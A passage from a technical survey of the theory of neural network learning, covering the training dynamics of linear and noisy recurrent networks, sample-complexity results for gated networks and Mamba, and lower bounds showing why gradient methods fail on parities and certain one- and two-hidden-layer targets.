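Later work relaxed some of the requirements. *Learning Unstable Dynamical Systems with Time-Weighted Logarithmic Loss* (2020) changes the loss so that ordinary gradient descent can learn even unstable systems without projection. In *Online Stochastic Gradient Descent Learns Linear Dynamical Systems from A Single Trajectory*, Reyhanian and Haupt (2021) prove that SGD recovers the weights of a stable linear system from one noisy sequence, if the weights have a particular standard form. *Non-asymptotic and Accurate Learning of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2020)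 gives guarantees for gradient descent on nonlinear state equations, but the learner observes the state at every step. Each step then becomes a separate regression problem, which removes the main difficulty of recurrent learning.

### One eigenvalue sets the memory

Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, tracked the weights during training. Their network has N linear neurons in continuous time. Without recurrent input, each neuron's response to an input decays as e^(−t). The target output decays more slowly, as e^(−c_* t). With c_* = 0.2, its time constant is five times as long, and to match this the recurrent matrix needs an eigenvalue of 1 − c_* = 0.8. The inputs are white noise, and all weights start as independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ. After scaling by 1/√N, the eigenvalues of the initial recurrent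 matrix fill a disc of radius σ.

If σ is small, training begins with an alignment phase. The read-in vector, which feeds the input to the neurons, and the readout vector, which produces the output, amplify each other and turn towards the average of their starting directions. The recurrent matrix grows along the same direction, until one eigenvalue leaves the disc at about time

((1 + c_*)/2) ln(1 + 4(1 + c_*)/σ).

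For c_* = 0.2 this is 1.9 at σ = 0.2 and 3.3 at σ = 0.02. The delay from small weights therefore grows only logarithmically in 1/σ, whereas in deep linear networks with three or more layers it grows as a power of 1/σ.

After alignment, two numbers describe the whole network. Its response to an input t time units ago is u²e^(−ct), where u is the common size of the read-in and readout weights and 1 − c is the escaped eigenvalue. They follow

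dc/ds = u² (u²/(2c²) − 2/(c + c_*)²),

du/ds = −u (u²/c − 2/(c + c_*)),

where s is training time. These equations are gradient descent, up to a choice of learning rates, on the loss

u⁴/(2c) − 2u²/(c + c_*) + 1/(2c_*).

For c_* = 0.2, a network with zero output has a loss of 2.5. Adjusting u while c stays at 1 can reduce the loss only to 1.11, at u² = 1.67, so the rest of the reduction has to come from a longer memory. The solution is u = 1 and c = 0.2. In a simulation with 250 neurons, σ = 0.2 and the same c_*, the escaped eigenvalue closely followed the prediction, although the network had 63,000 trainable weights.

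Memory can lengthen very suddenly. Bordelon and colleagues solve the case in which u is fixed at 1 and c_* approaches zero:

c(s)³ = c(0)³ − 4.5s.

Starting from c = 1, the memory time 1/c doubles only after 87.5% of the training time, and reaches 10 after 99.9%. The loss curve therefore has a long plateau followed by a sharp drop.

With large starting weights, the network does not need a new eigenvalue. As the width goes to infinity, a network in the near-initialization regime can learn the target exactly if and only if c_* lies between 1 − σ and 1 + σ. This allows memory times up to 10 when σ = 0.9, but only up to 1.25 when σ = 0.2.

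The analysis is harder for richer targets. A damped oscillation needs a pair of eigenvalues, and Bordelon and colleagues describe their motion only when training starts with both already escaped. In simulations with three time scales, the eigenvalues collide, separate and collide again, and no reduced equations exist yet for this case. These results cover only linear networks, and they assume training on the exact expected loss, so they give no bound on the number of examples.

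*Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs* (Ger and Barak, 2026) extends such reduced descriptions to some nonlinear networks whose recurrent matrix has low rank. For a linear network of rank one, ten inner products among its four weight vectors determine the course of training. Only four of these products affect the output, so two networks with identical outputs can learn differently. In one simulated pair, only one network got stuck on a plateau. For nonlinear networks, similar equations become exact as the width goes to infinity, under a Gaussian assumption on the weights. These equations, too, describe training but do not bound test error.

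### Noise inside the network

Bordelon and colleagues' neurons are noiseless, so many directions of the hidden state can store the memory equally well. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *A Theory of Noisy Linear Recurrent Neural Network Learning Dynamics*, add noise to the neurons, with a strength s that differs between directions. During alignment, the read-in and readout weights grow along each direction at a rate of

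√(s²/16 + 1/(1 + c_*)²) − s/4,

if the neurons leak at rate 1 and there is no penalty on the weights. For c_* = 0.2, the rate is 0.785 at s = 0.2 and 0.620 at s = 1. After 10 units of training time, this difference alone makes the quieter direction about five times stronger. The network's choice of direction thus depends less on its random start.

Without a penalty, training can suppress the noise with no loss of accuracy by making the read-in weights ever larger and the readout weights ever smaller while their product stays near 1. A penalty (κ/2)(|u|² + |v|²) on the two weight vectors prevents this. For c_* = 1 and κ = 0.2, once the noise strength along the aligned direction exceeds about 2.15, the best solution is a network that always outputs zero. For small κ the threshold is about 1/(2c_*κ), so there is no threshold when κ = 0.

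If both scales are instead frozen at 1, the network reduces noise by forgetting faster. For c_* = 0.2 and a noise strength of 1, the best c is 0.48, which shortens the memory time from 5 to 2.1. At a strength of 3 or more, no finite c is optimal, and training shortens the memory without limit. These results also concern linear networks and the course of training, not the number of examples.

### How much data a long lag needs

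The influence of an input on later states can vanish over many steps, and with it the training signal. Livi (2025), in *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, asks how many training sequences it takes to distinguish what remains from noise. A gated network, such as the LSTM, computes multipliers at each step that decide how much of the old state to keep. Let f(ℓ) measure how strongly gradient signals from ℓ steps ago enter the weight updates. The required number of sequences is then about

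N(ℓ) ≈ f(ℓ)^(−κ), with κ = α/(α − 1).

The number α, between 1 and 2, describes how heavy the tails of the gradient noise are. For Gaussian noise, α = 2 and κ = 2, so halving a signal quadruples the data needed, as usual. The table compares two kinds of fading for Gaussian noise, omitting constants.

| Lag ℓ | Exponential fading, f = 0.9^ℓ | Power-law fading, f = 1/ℓ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 100 |
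| 50 | 38,000 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 1.4 × 10^9 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 2 × 10^18 | 40,000 |

Doubling the data extends the longest learnable lag by about 3 steps with exponential fading, whatever the current length, and by 41% with power-law fading. Heavier tails increase the data needed in both cases. At α = 1.5, learning a lag of 100 takes about 5 × 10^13 sequences with exponential fading and a million with power-law fading.

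The law follows mathematically from the modelling assumption that the noise in a suitable summary of the gradients has a particular heavy-tailed distribution. The calculation of f keeps only the leading terms of the gradient. The result concerns whether a signal is detectable, and does not show that gradient descent uses the signal or reaches a low test error.

Livi (2026), in *Anti-Collapse Dynamics and the Emergence of Multi-Time-Scale Learning*, studies what determines the kind of fading. Power-law fading requires neurons with a broad range of time scales. Livi models the logarithm of each neuron's forgetting rate as a random process in which training pulls it towards a typical value, small noise spreads it, and rare large jumps push it far away. If the jumps exceed an explicit threshold, some very slow neurons persist and the fading follows a power law. Livi derives this result within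 the model, but assumes the random process, its steady state late in training and the constant pull on very slow neurons. In experiments, a network with frozen gates kept its exponential fading even when Livi injected heavy-tailed noise into its updates, so large jumps alone are not enough to produce power-law fading.

### State space models and the memory at the start

A state space model is a sequence network whose recurrence is linear, with nonlinear functions applied only between layers. *Memory Determines Learning Direction* (Guan, Kubota and colleagues, 2025) measures such a model's memory at each lag τ by how well a linear readout of the current state recovers the input from τ steps ago, on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores sum to at most the size of the state, so a state of 32 numbers could recall 32 inputs perfectly, or 320 inputs with a score of 0.1 each. The paper shows that the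 gradient contains almost no information about lags whose scores start near zero, and recommends initializing the model with weak memory that covers many lags.

Their derivation keeps the recurrent weights fixed, so it does not rule out that training could lengthen memory. Bordelon and colleagues' network does lengthen its memory from small weights, but its target makes this easier, because a response that fades as e^(−0.2t) also depends on recent inputs, which the untrained network still retains. If the target were only the input from 20 time units ago, the initial growth rate of the read-in and readout weights would fall from 0.83 to about 2 × 10^−9.

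Shandirasegaran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics*, prove a guarantee on new data for a simplified version of Mamba, a nonlinear state space model with a gate that depends on the input. At token x_t, the gate is g_t = sigmoid(w·x_t), and the new state is (1 − g_t) times the old state plus g_t times the new content. The simplified model has one Mamba layer followed by a two-layer ReLU network. Gradient descent trains the gate vector w and the hidden weights of the ReLU network, while the other weights keep their starting values.

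Each sequence has L tokens, and each token is a slightly noisy copy of one of d orthogonal patterns. Two patterns, o_+ and o_−, matter for the label, and the rest are filler. In the first data model, the more frequent of the two decides the label. If the two patterns' average shares of the tokens differ by Δ, the theorem requires about

N ≥ L²d/(η²Δ²)

examples, where η is the step size. For L = 100, d = 50, Δ = 0.1 and η = 1, this is 50 million, ignoring constants. Training opens the gate for the two relevant patterns and barely changes it for filler. The ReLU network needs width of about d², and the token noise must be below about 1/d.

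In the second data model, every sequence contains two copies of each relevant pattern, and the pattern whose copies are closer together decides the label. Here training closes the gate for filler and barely changes it for the relevant patterns. The required number of examples replaces Δ by

2^(−D_+) − 2^(−D_−),

where D_+ and D_− are the distances between the two o_+ tokens in positive and negative examples. If D_− is large, increasing D_+ from 2 to 10 multiplies the required data by about 65,000. The base 2 matches the gate's starting value of ½, which halves the stored content at each step, so the bound grows exponentially with the lag, as in Livi's exponential case. The paper's remarks reverse the inequality between the two distances, but its data model and experiments agree that nearby tokens are easier to learn from.

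According to both theorems, the expected hinge loss becomes exactly zero, which requires every prediction to have the right sign and a margin of at least 1. This can't be exactly true with Gaussian noise on the tokens, because a positive sequence has a tiny chance of looking like a negative one. Apart from such rare events, the theorems do establish low test error for a nonlinear recurrent model, but only for these two kinds of synthetic data.

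### When shared weights help

A deep feedforward network with a separate matrix at each step can compute anything a recurrent network can. Bauer, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs*, explain why the recurrent network may still learn more from less data. They consider very wide networks trained with noisy gradient descent until the distribution of the weights stops changing. The theory describes a trained network by the similarities between its hidden states at different steps and for different inputs. The equation that links one step to the next includes the similarities between steps only when the weights are shared.

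If the only input arrives at the first step and the only label at the last, the difference appears above a critical signal strength, which depends on

λ = y²/(v w^(T−2) u),

where y is the size of the label, T is the number of steps, and u, w and v set the starting variances of the read-in, recurrent and readout weights. Halving w with T = 10 multiplies λ by 256. Below the critical value, both networks have the same hidden similarities and make the same predictions. Above it, the recurrent network's hidden states line up across steps and its matrix gains an eigenvalue outside the random bulk, but its predictions remain similar to the feedforward network's. Bauer and colleagues derive the transition explicitly for linear networks with T = 4 and compute it numerically for longer ones.

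Recurrent and feedforward networks also make different predictions when there are labels at several steps. In one experiment, the target is a sine wave produced by rotating a two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle at each step, and only some steps have labels. Where labels are missing, the feedforward network predicts values near zero. The recurrent network fills in the missing values, and its matrix acquires the pair of eigenvalues that corresponds to the rotation. This happens because similarities can pass along a chain. If step 3 resembles step 2 and step 2 resembles step 1, shared weights also link step 3 to step 1. Bauer and colleagues derive this effect for linear networks with weak labels.

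The general equations include nonlinear activations, and simulated networks approach their predictions as the width grows. However, the equations describe the network only after training has converged. They do not show how long convergence takes or how many examples guarantee a given test error.

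## Functions that gradient methods cannot learn efficiently

Every learning theorem so far restricts the inputs, the target, the labels or the training procedure, and some such restriction is unavoidable. Deep networks of polynomial size can compute anything a polynomial-time program can, including encryption. Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, recount that one can turn encrypted messages into training data whose labels come from a simple network. A method that learned every small network from any inputs in polynomial time would therefore break the encryption. Lower bounds show which assumptions matter, and they differ mainly in which algorithms they rule out.

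### Dense parities

A parity function selects some of d input bits and outputs −1 if an odd number of them equal 1, and +1 otherwise. There are 2^d possible selections, and a random one is dense, meaning it contains about half of the bits. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proves that if the input bits are uniformly random, the gradient carries almost no information about which of them the target uses.

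Let p be the network's output, h the parity, and g_j the derivative of p with respect to weight j. For the squared loss, the only part of the gradient's component j that depends on the parity is −E[h(x) g_j(x)]. Any two different parities are uncorrelated, and each has mean square 1. The squares of E[h g_j] over all 2^d parities therefore add up to at most E[g_j²], so for a random parity the expected square is at most E[g_j²]/2^d. Summing over the weights gives

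variance of the gradient across parities ≤ G²/2^d,

where G² is the sum of the E[g_j²]. The bound holds for every architecture at every setting of its weights, and for the logistic loss too.

For d = 30, 2^d is about 1.07 billion, so changing the parity typically moves the gradient by only about G/33,000. A gradient averaged over n examples has a random error of about G/√n, which hides this difference until n reaches about a billion, the number of possible inputs. For d = 50, the difference is G/2^25, smaller than the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic on numbers of size G. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a one-hidden-layer ReLU network of width 10d on random parities, although about 3d/2 neurons are enough to represent any of them. Around d = 30, the network's accuracy stayed at chance level.

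The examples do contain enough information to determine the unknown selection. Each one gives a linear equation modulo 2 for it, and for d = 30, Gaussian elimination on 40 examples finds the selection with probability above 99.9%.

The argument averages over an unknown parity, so it does not explain why a single fixed parity, such as the full parity over all d bits, is also hard to learn in practice. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) studies this case for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks. Any such result must depend on the model and the algorithm, because some learner could start with the right answer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention that a suitable LSTM learns the full parity.

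### One hidden layer and Gaussian inputs

Goel and colleagues build a similar family for Gaussian inputs out of ordinary ReLU neurons. For a set S of k coordinates, let

f_S(x) = Σ_w (w_1 w_2 ⋯ w_k) σ(w·x_S/√k),

where w runs over all 2^k vectors of signs and x_S contains the coordinates in S. This is a network with m = 2^k neurons. For k = 2 it equals

√2 · sign(x_1x_2) · min(|x_1|, |x_2|).

Reversing the sign of any coordinate in S reverses the sign of f_S. Two different sets S and S′ of size k each contain a coordinate that the other lacks, so the average of f_S f_S′ is zero. With d = 100 and 1,024 neurons, k is 10 and there are about 1.7 × 10^13 networks f_S. By the parity argument, the gradient of the squared loss barely depends on which of them produced the labels.

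The general bound says that a learner needs d^(c log m) queries, for some constant c, unless it can measure averages to within d^(−c log m). Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, independently proved a stronger bound, with the number of neurons in the exponent instead of its logarithm. Their target combines 2k ReLU neurons whose weight vectors lie in a randomly chosen plane in d dimensions, with output weights that make every moment of degree below k zero. Two random planes overlap by about d^(−1/2), so two such targets have a correlation of about d^(−k/2), or 10^−10 for d = 100 and k = 10. For 16 neurons and d = 100, with all constants set to 1, the general bound gives 10^8 and the stronger one 10^32.

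Both bounds apply to algorithms that use correlational queries, in which the label may only multiply a function of the input. They cover gradient descent on the squared loss for any network of polynomial size, and Goel and colleagues' bound also covers the logistic loss. They do not cover SGD on single examples or methods that transform the labels first. If the labels are random signs whose probabilities a network determines, Goel and colleagues rule out all efficient statistical-query algorithms.

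The hard targets violate the assumptions of the theorems that guarantee learning. Their weight vectors are linearly dependent, which Zhong and colleagues exclude, and their output weights have both signs, which Zheng excludes. When all output weights are positive, the matrix E[y(xxᵀ − I)] is positive on the subspace spanned by the teacher's weight vectors and zero on its orthogonal complement, so its leading eigenvectors reveal that subspace. Diakonikolas and colleagues use this to learn such networks, searching exhaustively within the k-dimensional subspace. In their hard family, the positive and negative terms cancel, so the matrix is zero.

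Algorithms other than gradient descent can still learn a small number of neurons. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) describes one, filtered PCA, that learns k neurons with output weights of either sign in time k^(poly(k/ε)) · poly(d). It selects examples by their labels before looking for important directions, so the correlational bounds do not apply. The exponent of d no longer grows with k, but the other factor is enormous. For k = 5 and ε = 0.1 it is 5^50, or about 10^35, even if the polynomial in the exponent is just k/ε.

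### Hardness for every efficient algorithm

For two hidden layers, Chen and colleagues prove hardness without any label noise, for Gaussian inputs and weights of polynomial size. They start from Boolean functions that are hard to learn and convert them to Gaussian inputs, improving a method of Daniely and Vardi:

1. Take a hard function of d bits, such as a parity, which a one-hidden-layer network can compute.
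2. Replace each bit by the sign of a Gaussian coordinate. A ReLU network cannot compute a sign exactly, so it uses a steep ramp around zero.
3. Make the network output zero whenever a coordinate lands on the ramp, where the approximation is wrong.

If the ramp runs from −0.001 to 0.001 and d = 100, about 8% of inputs have a coordinate on it. Anyone with Boolean examples can turn them into matching Gaussian ones by attaching random magnitudes to the bits and setting the label to zero where needed. An efficient learner for the Gaussian network would therefore also learn the Boolean function. The original method adds two hidden layers, and the version by Chen and colleagues adds only one.

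Applied to parities, this conversion rules out every efficient statistical-query algorithm without any unproved assumption. Many researchers had thought such a bound impossible for real-valued labels without noise, because an artificial algorithm can identify the target with few queries if any two functions in the class disagree almost everywhere. The converted networks avoid this problem because any two of them agree on a substantial share of inputs.

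A query bound does not rule out algorithms that use individual examples exactly, as Gaussian elimination does. To rule these out too, Chen and colleagues start from Learning with Rounding, a cryptographic problem of learning a secret vector from rounded inner products modulo an integer. Rounding destroys the exact equations that elimination needs. A polynomial-time learner for two-hidden-layer networks would solve this problem in quasipolynomial time, which cryptographers believe is impossible. If they are right, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these networks.

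*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves a similar result for one hidden layer when the labels have a small amount of Gaussian noise. The table compares these results, which all assume Gaussian inputs.

| Target | Labels | Algorithms ruled out | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, Goel and colleagues; Diakonikolas and colleagues | Exact | Correlational queries | None |
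| One hidden layer, *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* | Small Gaussian noise | All polynomial-time | Continuous Learning with Errors |
| Two hidden layers, Chen and colleagues | Exact | All statistical queries | None |
| Two hidden layers, Chen and colleagues | Exact | All polynomial-time | Learning with Rounding |
| Some constant depth, Chen and colleagues | Exact, at inputs the learner chooses | All polynomial-time | Decisional Diffie–Hellman or Learning with Errors |

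Even a single threshold neuron is hard to learn when the labels can be arbitrary, a setting called agnostic learning. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) proves this for half-spaces whose boundary passes through the origin. Earlier hardness results mostly needed a boundary away from the origin.

### What shallow networks must be able to approximate

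Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* that if three-layer networks cannot weakly approximate a ±1 target, gradient descent on a deep network cannot learn it either, even if the deep network can represent it exactly. A class of networks weakly approximates a target if some member has a lower loss than the constant prediction 0, by at least one over a polynomial.

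The proof first bounds the gradient at the start of training. With standard random weights, the derivative of the network's output with respect to any one weight is a function of the input with a moderate slope, and a three-layer network can approximate every such function. If the target were noticeably correlated with one of these derivatives, the three-layer network approximating that derivative would also weakly approximate the target, which contradicts the assumption. Every component of the gradient is therefore tiny, so the weights barely move and the same argument applies at the next step. After T steps the loss has fallen by at most a polynomial factor times T²/α, where α grows faster than any polynomial.

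One example is a square-wave version of Telgarsky's zigzag, which alternates between +1 and −1 on intervals of length 2^−n along the first coordinate. A network with about n layers can represent this square wave, but the wave's correlation with any function whose slope is at most s is at most s/2^(n+1). For s = 100, this bound is about 0.00005 at n = 20 and 5 × 10^−11 at n = 40.

The theorem assumes exact gradients and differentiable activations. It also treats the input dimension as fixed, because the width of the three-layer network grows exponentially with that dimension. The target is hard to learn because it is extremely steep. Malach and colleagues say that the theorem does not cover the target functions of Eldan and Shamir, which two-layer networks seem to approximate weakly.

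They also prove that an efficient statistical-query algorithm can weakly learn a class if and only if some kernel method with polynomially many features weakly approximates it. This is consistent with the proved advantages of depth, because a kernel method with a loss of 0.99 counts as a weak approximation, while a deep network might reach zero loss.

### A composed function with no visible parts

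Malach and colleagues also give a target that composes simple parts. Take n pairs of random signs (x_i, z_i), and let

F(x, z) = Π_i (x_i OR z_i), for i from 1 to n,

where +1 means true. A three-layer network of polynomial size can compute the ORs first and then their product. No two-layer network of polynomial size weakly approximates F.

Each OR is −1 (false) with probability ¼ and +1 otherwise, so its mean is ½, and the product of the other n − 1 has mean 2^−(n−1). The correlation between F and any one OR is √3 · 2^−n. For n = 20 that is about 0.0000017, and detecting it takes roughly 4 × 10^11 examples, about a third of all possible inputs. A lower layer that looks for features correlated with the label therefore detects almost no signal, even though the right features are easy to compute. If the product runs over an unknown subset of the pairs, no efficient statistical-query algorithm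 does noticeably better than guessing.

### Hierarchies that amplify noise

*Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions* (Li and Mossel, 2025) shows that compositions of nonlinear functions in a tree generally become less correlated with simple functions as the tree gets deeper. The inputs are independent, and each function in the tree reads a separate group of inputs.

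Let Y be a copy of the input X in which each bit keeps its value with probability ρ and otherwise takes a fresh random value. The noise stability of f is the correlation between f(X) and f(Y). A product of s random signs has noise stability ρ^s. If at least a share ε of a function's variance lies outside its linear part, its noise stability is therefore at most

(1 − ε)ρ + ερ².

The function one level up receives inputs with this lower correlation, so the loss repeats at every level.

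The majority of three signs equals (x_1 + x_2 + x_3 − x_1x_2x_3)/2, so a quarter of its variance comes from the nonlinear term. In a tree of such majorities, each level turns a correlation of ρ into ¾ρ + ¼ρ³. Starting from ρ = 0.9, the correlation is 0.86 after one level, 0.55 after five and 0.17 after ten. A ten-level tree has 59,049 inputs. If every node instead multiplies two signs, each level squares the correlation, and ten levels reduce it from 0.9 to about 10^−47.

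Low noise stability also limits how well low-degree polynomials can correlate with f. The correlation of f with any polynomial of degree D is at most ρ^(−D/2) times the square root of the noise stability. A polynomial therefore needs a degree that grows exponentially with depth to keep a constant correlation with f.

How hard a tree is to learn by noisy gradient descent depends on the functions at its nodes. Li and Mossel consider fully connected networks whose random initialization treats all inputs alike, with as many irrelevant inputs as relevant ones. When every node is uncorrelated with each of its inputs, as with products, the computation needed to beat chance grows faster than any polynomial in the number of inputs. For majorities the lower bound is only polynomial, so it does not exclude efficient learning. This difference fits the correlations, since the label of the ten-level majority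 tree has a correlation of 2^−10, or about 0.001, with each input bit, while the label of the product tree has none.

Li and Mossel also prove superpolynomial query bounds that cover trees of majorities with logarithmic depth that read an unknown subset of the bits. These bounds are for agnostic learning, where the labels need not follow the tree exactly, so they do not show that learning from exact labels is hard.

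The result does not conflict with the theorem of Ren and colleagues on random hierarchy models, because in those models the label generates the inputs, which makes the inputs dependent. Ren and colleagues cite Li and Mossel to explain why they require the label to correlate with lower-level parts. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) proposes a similar criterion, in which depth helps only if each layer makes a new low-degree signal detectable by the next.

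### Plain SGD and flat saddles

Statistical query bounds replace the sampling noise of SGD with arbitrary errors, which can make learning look harder than it is. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) proves lower bounds directly for ordinary one-pass SGD. For one neuron, each step adds a multiple of the current input to the weights. If the gradient contains little signal, these steps behave like a random walk that spreads evenly over all d directions, so the weights' overlap with any relevant direction stays near 1/√d.

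If rare, very large values of a_t do not dominate the walk, the theorem gives a lower bound of about d^(k−1) examples for information exponent k ≥ 2. Earlier bounds of this size applied to modified versions of SGD or to query models. For periodic functions of one hidden direction, the number of examples that SGD on two-layer networks needs grows faster than any polynomial in d.

The difficulty need not come from bad local minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) studies tree tensor networks, in which each node of a tree multiplies together the signals from its children. These networks can represent every parity, so gradient descent cannot learn all the functions they represent in polynomial time. Yet for each of these functions, every local minimum with minimum-norm weights is global. Furman and colleagues checked the proof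 in Lean.

One explanation for why gradient methods struggle to learn parities is that the loss has flat saddle points. Near a half-learned solution for a parity of n bits, moving a small distance d lowers the loss by at most order d^(n/2). With n = 30, moving a distance of 0.1 lowers the loss by at most about 10^−15, up to constants. A theorem shows that these saddles exist, but not that training from random weights always reaches them.

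### What the bounds do not exclude

The parity bound can fail for special initializations. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that SGD with small enough batches learns parities in polynomial time from a carefully constructed initialization that does not depend on the parity. More generally, SGD on single examples can simulate any polynomial-time learning algorithm if the network is designed to do so. Goel and colleagues point out that an unconditional lower bound for all such uses of SGD would prove P ≠ NP.

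Richer labels can also make learning easier. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network k small images, each showing a line that slopes up or down, and asked for the parity of the k slopes. Training on the parity alone made no progress once k was large enough. With an added label for each slope, training took 2,500 steps, compared with 20,000 without them. Daniely gets a similar benefit from labels at every level of a hierarchy.

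*Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) considers models that produce an answer through a chain of intermediate steps. Learning them from questions and final answers alone is cryptographically hard, but it can become easy when the training data include the steps. The paper argues that learning can become hard again when the steps come from several thinkers with different methods.

Most of these bounds concern the hardest targets in a class under uniform or Gaussian inputs, and real data may be quite different. Karchmer and Malach point out that parities become much easier to learn when the bits are biased.
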